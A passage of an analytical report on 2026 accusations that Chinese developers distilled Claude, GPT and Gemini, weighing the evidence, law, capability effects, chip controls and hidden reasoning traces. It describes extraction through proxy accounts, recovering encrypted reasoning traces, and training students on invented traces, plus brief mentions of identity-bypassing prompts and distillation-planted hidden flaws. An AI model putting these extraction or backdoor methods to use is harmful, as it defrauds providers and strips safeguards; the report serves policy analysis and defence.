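| SenseTime | None | None | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them from Alibaba. The counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they cover periods of such different lengths. DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day for two weeks, while Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day for three months.

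Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators on 10 June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic counted over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Even if all of those took place in May or later, some 122 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks up to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to the company. The September report gives a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which makes a real increase plausible.

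Also, not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build the company's training infrastructure, which isn't distillation.

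Shared intermediaries make the totals even less certain. Alibaba bought access through proxy resellers, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An accurate count for each company therefore requires attributing individual requests rather than whole accounts.

Anthropic's account also has a problem with dates. It says that Alibaba's campaign distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that one model in the 3.6 series, Qwen3.6 Plus, was already heavily used on OpenRouter in early April. The exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July therefore cannot have helped train it. Alibaba may have collected other data earlier, or Anthropic may mean later models in the series. Either way, it would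 be a mistake to assume that the 151 million exchanges were the training material for all three generations of Qwen.

### The US government takes up the charge

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum on what he called adversarial distillation. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", run mainly from China through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also claimed the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The word "appear" leaves open the possibility that a copy does well on tests but less well in use.

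The State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the matter abroad. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's February post named the same three companies, so the cable may repeat Anthropic's findings rather than confirm them.

The most detailed official document is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies probably had sources besides Anthropic, because they name StepFun, which does not appear in Anthropic's disclosures,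 and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which do.

The agencies also conclude that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because a company can send a great many requests and gain little from them.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China went further in a report on 20 November. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and the chairmen write of "stolen intelligence". The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, but they had approached these companies about their use of Chinese models, and the companies would have little way of knowing how Chinese developers trained those models. The committees' evidence on extraction came from the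 September advisory, consultations with American developers and classified briefings. The classified briefings may contain new evidence, but the report otherwise rests largely on accusations that were already public, so it adds little independent support for them.

### Dates that do not fit

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* presents the advisory's lists of teacher models as a sign that the advisory is detailed. Outsiders can check these lists more easily than the rest of the advisory, and the list for DeepSeek doesn't hold up well.

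DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that it distilled twelve American models to train them, between late 2024 and mid-2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps an entry called "GPT-4 Mini" existed when DeepSeek trained R1. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies describe.

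DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 under the same names, R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times up to December. GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore have supplied data for a late version of V3, but not for any published version of R1. The agencies date R1 to early 2025 in the same passage. Their entry on DeepSeek does not explain the discrepancy, and they do not appear to have issued a version of the document after 1.0 that does.

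The advisory is also careless with some model names. It lists a "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never released, though there is a GPT-4.1 nano. Moonshot's list has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which is a nickname for the same model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have used it as a teacher without a fraudulent account. These mistakes don't make the basic accusation false, but they suggest that nobody familiar with the products checked the lists, and they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was used to train which.

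The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to judge. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 about five weeks later. Moonshot may have had even less time to extract data, because eWeek dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June. Nathan Lambert objects on natolambert that, given this timeline, Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3 or for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. He regards fine-tuning on a teacher's text as only the start of post-training, so five weeks leaves very little time for the rest.

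Five weeks is enough time to collect data, and MiniMax took only a day to switch to a new Claude model, so Moonshot could have added a late batch of Fable answers to a nearly finished model. But Anthropic, which has the logs, says Moonshot's campaign was aimed at its Opus models. It reports only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Moonshot might have obtained Fable answers in a way Anthropic did not trace, such as buying transcripts. Still, the public evidence favors Lambert's view that Opus data may well have gone into K3, while Fable data probably contributed little or nothing.

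### What Chinese documents show

The firmest evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, which NDTV carried in November 2026. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model.

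In these papers, the people who trained the student model name the teacher model and publicly describe their methods. But the experiments involved older models and, where Reuters gives a number, thousands of examples instead of millions. Universities did much of the work, and of the companies that Washington accuses, only Alibaba appears among the teams Reuters describes. The papers establish that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but they cannot confirm that Alibaba sent 151 million requests to Claude.

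*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one clear example, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers per question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. In another, researchers from a unit of the People's Liberation Army trained small models on GPT-3.5's summaries of computer code and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision. Cheung notes that Chinese journals often publish one or two years after the work is done, so these papers describe the models of 2023 and 2024.

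His argument that Chinese researchers are learning to hide their copying is weaker. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to avoid detection in distillation attacks. Judging by its title and his own footnote, the paper is instead about using distillation to plant a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together. Three of his footnotes also appear to be attached to the wrong claims. For example, the footnote for a paper on prompt injection with images of tanks and warships leads to a paper on watermarks. His summary calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, but his conclusion, which fits his evidence better, says that its role "is not decisive".

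Cheung also describes a test in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts that get around a model's trained identity. The answers identified Alibaba's Qwen-Max as Claude and named OpenAI as the creator of DeepSeek-V3. Lambert regards such errors as a by-product of fine-tuning on another model's text, especially its reasoning. They can also come from chatbot answers that other people have posted on the web, so the test can raise suspicion about a model, but researchers can't use it to distinguish deliberate collection from accidental exposure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark designed to survive training could be much stronger proof, if the government published the tests.

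### How the companies and Beijing have replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on Anthropic's February post. DeepSeek had said earlier that it did not deliberately pretrain V3-Base on synthetic data. That is a partial defence, but it does not address most of the accusation, because a developer would normally use a closed model's answers at another stage of training.

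Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. That could be true even if Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers, because a developer can improve the architecture and also train on a rival's text. OpenAI has since said that it stopped an attempt to get at its models' hidden reasoning and traced some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This is a weaker attribution than that of Anthropic, which blames Moonshot itself.

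China has responded more sharply in public than in private. Its embassy in Washington called the White House memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. But when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments, the official said. Reuters also found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in general, especially for manufacturing, but contain no instruction to distil American models. Developers have recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which suggests that they expect rules.

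The essay from Fudan University makes the fullest case against the accusations. It argues that they reflect a double standard, because American researchers built the early models Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of OpenAI's models or from conversations with them, and nobody called that theft. It adds that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These are fair points about consistency, although university research projects are not closely comparable to a commercial rival with thousands of fake accounts. The essay is wrong to cite Cursor as an American company that distilled a Chinese model, because Cursor built Composer 2 on the published weights of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released for others to build on. A better example would have been Thinking Machines, which used text from Kimi to train Inkling.

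### What is lawful, what breaks a contract and what might be theft

Training one model on another's outputs is not illegal in itself. The White House memorandum, Anthropic and the three agencies acknowledge that distillation has legitimate uses.

Distilling a closed model from its outputs can break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's February accusations alleged violations of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. A provider can close an account for breaking its terms, or sue. Suing a company in China over a service it was never allowed to buy may be harder, and a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data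 vendors, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's terms applied to SenseTime's use of them.

Some of the alleged methods would be unlawful whatever their purpose. Anthropic says that proxy resellers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys. It also says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to Claude, some containing names, email addresses and company data, which probably violates privacy laws. The victims of such fraud or misuse of personal data include people who have no stake in the rivalry between AI developers.

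Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. The State Department used the word in April, while the Commerce officials in Chengdu said only that some activities *could* amount to theft of intellectual property. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose article Cheung summarises, argues that the providers' clauses are practically unenforceable and that copyright protects expression, whereas distillation takes a model's capabilities. He proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object. The essay from Fudan found no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. The American side's best argument may be that hidden reasoning traces are trade secrets, because the law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and providers now work to hide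 the traces. It is much harder to argue that ordinary answers are secret, since any paying customer can read them. Congress is trying to make up for the lack of clear law with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April.

Diplomacy has not settled the matter either. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said they had discussed AI, but China's account of the meeting left out chip controls, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. The APEC leaders' joint declaration is not binding. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook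 on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes commitments on AI governance and intellectual property in the cultural and creative industries, but none on distillation.

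## How much do followers gain from distillation?

Anthropic's logs record how often Chinese developers queried Claude, but not how much this improved their models. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two other people called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and the version of the article NDTV carried gives no measurement to support either view.

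A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a closed model's outputs and once without. Only the developers have the data to do this, and the accused companies do not appear to have published such a comparison. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays. She thought it gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the primary reason they keep up.

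### A main reason or one factor among several

As Toner points out, a developer can only use distillation as part of a larger process. That process also needs algorithms, other data and chips. Removing any of these would leave a much worse model, so each could be called the main reason for a developer's progress, and we can't divide the credit between them. It makes more sense to ask how much worse, or how much later, a model would have been without the closed model's outputs.

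Toner considers several other factors at least as important as distillation, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly told DW that much of Kimi's success comes from talent, infrastructure and resources. Some of the other factors are illicit. Stolen parameters would give a rival the entire model, which distillation can't do. Valuable secrets about training methods often fit into a few sentences, and researchers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Two weeks before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes from the data company Mercor.

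The timing also makes the US official's claim harder to accept. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American think tank, measures the gap between Chinese and American models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025. The industrial-scale campaigns in the US agencies' account start in late 2024, which left them little time to affect that narrowing. By November 2025 the gap had grown again, to about 9 points.

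Distillation may still have helped. Chinese developers may have copied a lot before anyone tracked it, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores cannot show how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation and how much was their own.

The gap may also have narrowed less than it seems. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the April White House memorandum's claim that distilled models match the originals only on "select benchmarks". *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) compares the risk of overestimating China to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. Lebovic replies that copies are no longer always worse, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1. Lambert likewise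 notes in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus.

### How much reinforcement learning leaves to the teacher

Lambert argues on natolambert that distillation matters less than it used to. Fine-tuning on example answers, he says, once supplied a much larger part of a model's improvement over its base model. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning, which supplies more of the final performance and requires the student model to make its own attempts. He expects this trend to continue. He also thinks distillation helps most in fields that are new to the developer, so it could add little to a model's average score but a great deal to its score in a new field such as physics.

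Some of Lambert's evidence is now out of date. In February he called DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible because Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges. In September Anthropic reported 12.1 million over two weeks in July, about 80 times as many. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so even at the low end DeepSeek would have collected about 120 billion tokens. That is six times the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, and he had written that making that set ten times larger would be very reasonable. By that standard, DeepSeek's traffic was large enough to matter. But his argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the count.

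Beren Millidge makes a stronger version of that argument. He thinks the hard parts of reinforcement learning are finding varied exercises that the model cannot cheat on, grading its answers reliably, and learning from attempts that an older version of the model made. Getting the model's first few correct attempts is rarely the obstacle, in his view. Developers have to solve the hard parts themselves, he says, so losing access to a teacher would not hurt them much.

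But a closed model can help with two of the problems on his list. Anthropic says that one purpose of the campaigns was to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. How much this helps depends on the quality of those tasks and grades, which nobody outside the companies knows.

Kevin Xu thinks developers turn to distillation because they lack data, and that the shortage is worst at independent developers. He noted in Interconnected that Anthropic had so far accused only independent developers of distillation. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi too, so that observation no longer supports his explanation.

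A company with plenty of data may still take more when it is cheap, so heavy use of distillation does not prove dependence on it. But the large companies' own data probably would not be a good replacement. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning by software agents. Xu mentions ByteDance's videos and usage data from Xiaomi's devices, but a model would learn very little about repairing a program from videos.

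Wildeford and Bearman worry that the gains from distillation compound. A model that has learned to program from Claude can write training code, generate data and run tests, which helps its developer build the next model. Benchmark scores could therefore understate the value of distillation. But engineers who use Claude directly get the same help without training a model on its answers, so part of the gain comes from access to Claude rather than from distillation. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". They recommend sanctions anyway, because they think developers who distill currently risk almost nothing.

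### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI tried to quantify the benefit of distillation. It asked how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them. A method narrows this gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the leaders. If a new algorithm doubles everyone's efficiency, the leaders still have ten times as much effective computing power. Epoch AI applied this test to three ways of keeping up.

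A follower could invent better methods faster than the leaders do. Scarcity encourages invention, and DeepSeek has produced notable techniques, including the group-based reinforcement learning it used for R1. But testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and the leaders have more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models. Some inventions also save more computation in larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore expects the search for better methods to favour the leaders, if anyone.

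A follower could also reproduce the leaders' inventions. Working from little public information, a small academic team came close to the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. The team's program scored 80.3 per cent on a prediction contest's accuracy measure, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Some of the developers that followed OpenAI in building reasoning models used several times less training computation than it did.

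Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that instantly understood a new method might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the leaders' results. The leaders can also learn from the followers, especially from those that publish their models and methods.

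Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up, since it helps them much more than it helps the leaders. Epoch estimates that distillation could make a follower's computing power several times more effective, but calls the evidence patchy and its own conclusion weak.

### What the several-fold estimate rests on

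Some of the evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious because it suggests that the estimate depends mostly on the choice of test.

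Some of the gain in these figures comes from learning to reason at length, which a model can do without a teacher. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost as well after reinforcement learning alone as after distillation. Losing access to a teacher would therefore lower a developer's score on this test far less than the hundredfold saving suggests.

Counting only pretraining computation also leaves out the computation that long answers require. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so the model takes more computation to train and run. The paper compared small reasoning models with larger models trained on ordinary answers, at equal total computation. In most cases the larger model was the better use of that computation. Reasoning models were competitive only at 7 billion parameters or more, and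 mainly on open-ended tasks.

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

OpenAI's "mini" models are a third piece of evidence. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. However, a reduction in tokens is not equivalent to a reduction in parameters, and Epoch AI admits that neither converts directly into a reduction in computing power.

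*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports savings of about the same size. Its small models were distilled from an earlier, larger member of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. By the paper's calculation, training them took 2 to 10 times less computation than training comparable small models from scratch. But they were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens with a teacher from the same family, and a rival collecting Claude's answers through resellers would be in a much worse position.

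This evidence makes a gain of two to six times plausible, but none of it measures how much a large Chinese developer gained from a closed American model. Most of the students were small. The teachers were either open-weight models or the student developer's own models, apart from whatever closed-model text went into Olmo 3.

Epoch AI adds caveats that mostly lower its estimate. Besides the limited capacity of small student models and the need for reinforcement learning, it mentions that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so that they do worse elsewhere. Leading developers could also withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

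Epoch AI does not expect the quantity of data to be the problem. It estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges, which would bring the total to about 130 billion at the same length. Either figure is ample, since the student models DeepSeek trained needed only about 4 billion tokens. The number of useful tokens could be much lower, because a software agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so adding up the exchanges counts the same text many times.

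### From an efficiency gain to a delay in months

Epoch AI does not convert its estimate into time. The conversion below is only an illustration, with assumed inputs.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for how efficiently a developer uses it. Suppose a follower's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and distillation multiplies it by a further factor *m*. If the follower loses distillation, it must wait until ordinary growth has made up for the missing factor. This takes *d* years, where

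*gᵈ* = *m*, and therefore *d* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

We assume that each year the follower's computing power grows fivefold and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third, which gives a growth rate of *g* = 15. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, roughly supports the threefold figure. It reports that algorithmic advances have halved the computing power needed about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The fivefold figure is an assumption. The table also shows a follower whose computing power only doubles each year (*g* = 6) and one that grows twice as fast as the main example (*g* = 30).

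| Efficiency gain lost (*m*) | Delay at *g* = 6 | Delay at *g* = 15 | Delay at *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 3 times | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 7 months | 6 months |

At *g* = 15, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power lags by about ten months. Distillation that makes the follower's computing power three times as effective would cut the lag to about five months. On these assumptions, losing distillation would double the follower's lag but set it back by less than half a year.

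These delays are probably too long, because the calculation leaves out anything that might replace the lost teacher. Suppose Claude had tripled the follower's efficiency, and an open-weight teacher and more practice would double it. The follower then loses a factor of 1.5, and the delay at *g* = 15 falls from five months to less than two. If Lambert is right that distillation contributes less with each generation, *m* shrinks over time, and blocking distillation later would delay followers less than blocking it now.

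Under the formula, losing distillation delays a follower's models by a constant amount, because its effective compute is lower but still grows at the same rate. If effective compute is permanently cut to a third, every later model arrives about five months late.

The delay would increase if losing the teacher also reduced *g*, as Wildeford and Bearman's argument about compounding implies. Suppose the leader continues at 15 while the follower, without Claude's help in its research, drops to 12. The follower then falls about one more month behind each year, which would double a five-month delay after five years. Over a long period, the effect on research speed could therefore matter as much as the lost training data, but there is no good estimate of its size.

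### Chip controls and distillation

Reuters reported that distillation could undercut American controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines the controls, but argues that it also strengthens the case for them, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes both points in *AI Distillation Attacks*, and takes the second from Anthropic.

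Anthropic's claim about chips is weak if it refers to training on the collected text. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token, so a model like R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about 2 × 10²² calculations to train on 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that all of R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the extra training would add about half a per cent. Generating the text takes far more work, but that happens on Anthropic's chips.

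Distillation needs so little computing power that the US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres would barely affect it, though the rule would seriously hinder a developer building a new model. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Running at a third of their rated speed, those chips could complete the distillation step, training a model like R1 on 100 billion tokens, in about a day. Training R1 from scratch would take them about six months.

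Anthropic's claim is stronger if it refers to everything else a developer needs. Distilled text is of little use without a capable base model and the reinforcement learning that follows, and both need a lot of computing power. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, useful to companies that have money but cannot buy enough chips. Even so, he thinks restricting chip sales would be much easier than restricting distillation and have far more effect.

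If distillation multiplies whatever computing power a developer has, halving the developer's chips halves its effective compute with or without distillation, so the delay formula gives the same delay in both cases. Distillation would then offset some of the effect of the controls without making further restrictions less effective. This supports Anthropic's narrower point that fast progress by Chinese developers does not prove the controls have failed, but it does not show that distillation makes the controls more valuable.

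The multiplication may not hold exactly. A developer short of chips can use Claude's traces to avoid a long search for working solutions, whereas one with plenty of chips has enough to run the search. A former Alibaba engineer described the appeal similarly to Reuters, saying that the answer to one expensive query can be reused many times. If distillation helps most where chips are scarcest, it does weaken the chip controls, because each cut in supply makes a teacher model more valuable.

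Chip controls can also make a block on distillation more effective. In the table, losing a factor of three delays a follower by five months at *g* = 15 and seven at *g* = 6, because slower growth takes longer to make up the same loss. A developer short of chips is also less able to use practice in place of a teacher's traces.

American policy in 2026 did not consistently deny Chinese developers both teacher models and chips. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports export approval figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in the week the overseas rule took effect. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, including 75,000 for Alibaba. Approved chips may not be delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping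 H200s to China. But 75,000 such chips would be about a hundred times the limit in the overseas rule. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign, and with that many chips Alibaba could replace much of what it would lose if Anthropic managed to block its access.

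## Does hiding or altering the chain of thought stop distillation?

A provider that hides its model's chain of thought withholds the text that is most useful for training a student model. But it still sells the model's answers, and other models still show their reasoning. How much this hinders a developer trying to catch up depends on how much a student can learn from answers alone and how good the other teacher models are. Researchers have also looked for a compromise, such as a trace that people can read but that is of little use for training a student.

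### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show

OpenAI has hidden the raw traces of its hosted reasoning models since o1, the first, in 2024. Users see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini, "for safety", according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Vercel, which resells access to OpenAI's models, mentions the same option for summaries in its instructions for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

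The s1 experiment relied on raw reasoning traces that Gemini still returned in early 2025. Google then removed them from its API and, later that year, from AI Studio, its web tool for developers. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google employee explained that AI Studio had kept the traces longer because developers had a good use for them. Lambert's explanation that Google removed them for fear of distillation is a guess.

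Anthropic restricted access to reasoning traces gradually. When it released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, a smaller model began summarising long traces, but most traces were still short enough to appear in full. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's API documentation, says that no setting now returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model from the one they are using, and on the newest models they see nothing readable unless they request it. *Thinking* gives the reason as "preventing misuse". Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says more specifically that the company encrypts traces to prevent distillation, and warns that a student model can inherit a model's capabilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

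All three providers still send the full trace to the customer's software, but in encrypted form. The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and the provider avoids storing it by having the customer's software keep it and send it back. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the encrypted trace as a random-looking string that customers are not meant to look at. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues report in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that they recovered hidden traces from all three companies' commercial services and disclosed the flaw to the companies.

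Anthropic has tightened its rules on encrypted traces. On several recent models, an API account opened since 31 August 2026 can no longer use these traces after changing the part of the conversation that precedes them. The rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic started with new accounts because most of the distillation abuse it sees comes from them. Such measures can be judged only by what developers can still collect, and no provider has published figures on that.

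### Learning from answers when the trace is missing

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how well hiding reasoning traces protects against distillation. They treated DeepSeek's R1 as a closed model and withheld its traces from most of their student models. Because R1 does show its traces, they could also train students on the real traces and compare the results.

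The students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on R1's replies to 10,000 questions. Some received only the answers, and others also received short summaries written to resemble those of commercial services. For a third group, a helper model invented a chain of thought for each answer, having learned to do this from a model much weaker than R1. The table shows the students' scores in per cent. JEEBench contains mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

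| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Answers and invented traces, no summaries | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Answers and invented traces, with summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
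| Answers and R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on R1's answers alone made Qwen clearly worse on both tests and barely helped Llama. These results support Lambert's view that answers without reasoning are hard to train on.

Students trained on invented traces and summaries kept roughly half of the benefit of real traces, and in one case all of it. On JEEBench, Qwen's score rose by 15.4 points with real traces and 8.0 with invented ones. On MATH-500, Llama's score rose by 17.5 points with real traces and 8.1 with invented ones. Llama's gain on JEEBench was as large with invented traces as with real ones, while Qwen's MATH-500 score hardly changed with either. Results were worse on the programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where Qwen gained 4.3 points from real traces and 2.0 from invented ones, and Llama's score fell with both.

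The method depended heavily on the summaries. Without them, the invented traces added 1.4 points to Qwen's JEEBench score and 2.7 to Llama's on MATH-500, while the other two scores fell below their levels before training. Zhang and colleagues still call the method effective because the students mostly beat those trained on answers alone. But a developer would compare its student with the model it started from, and by that standard most of the benefit disappeared. Without summaries, a helper trained on R1's own traces did much better, but a developer facing a truly closed model would have no such traces. A provider could therefore make distillation somewhat harder by withholding the summaries too. Anthropic does this by default on its newest models, but any customer can switch the summaries back on.

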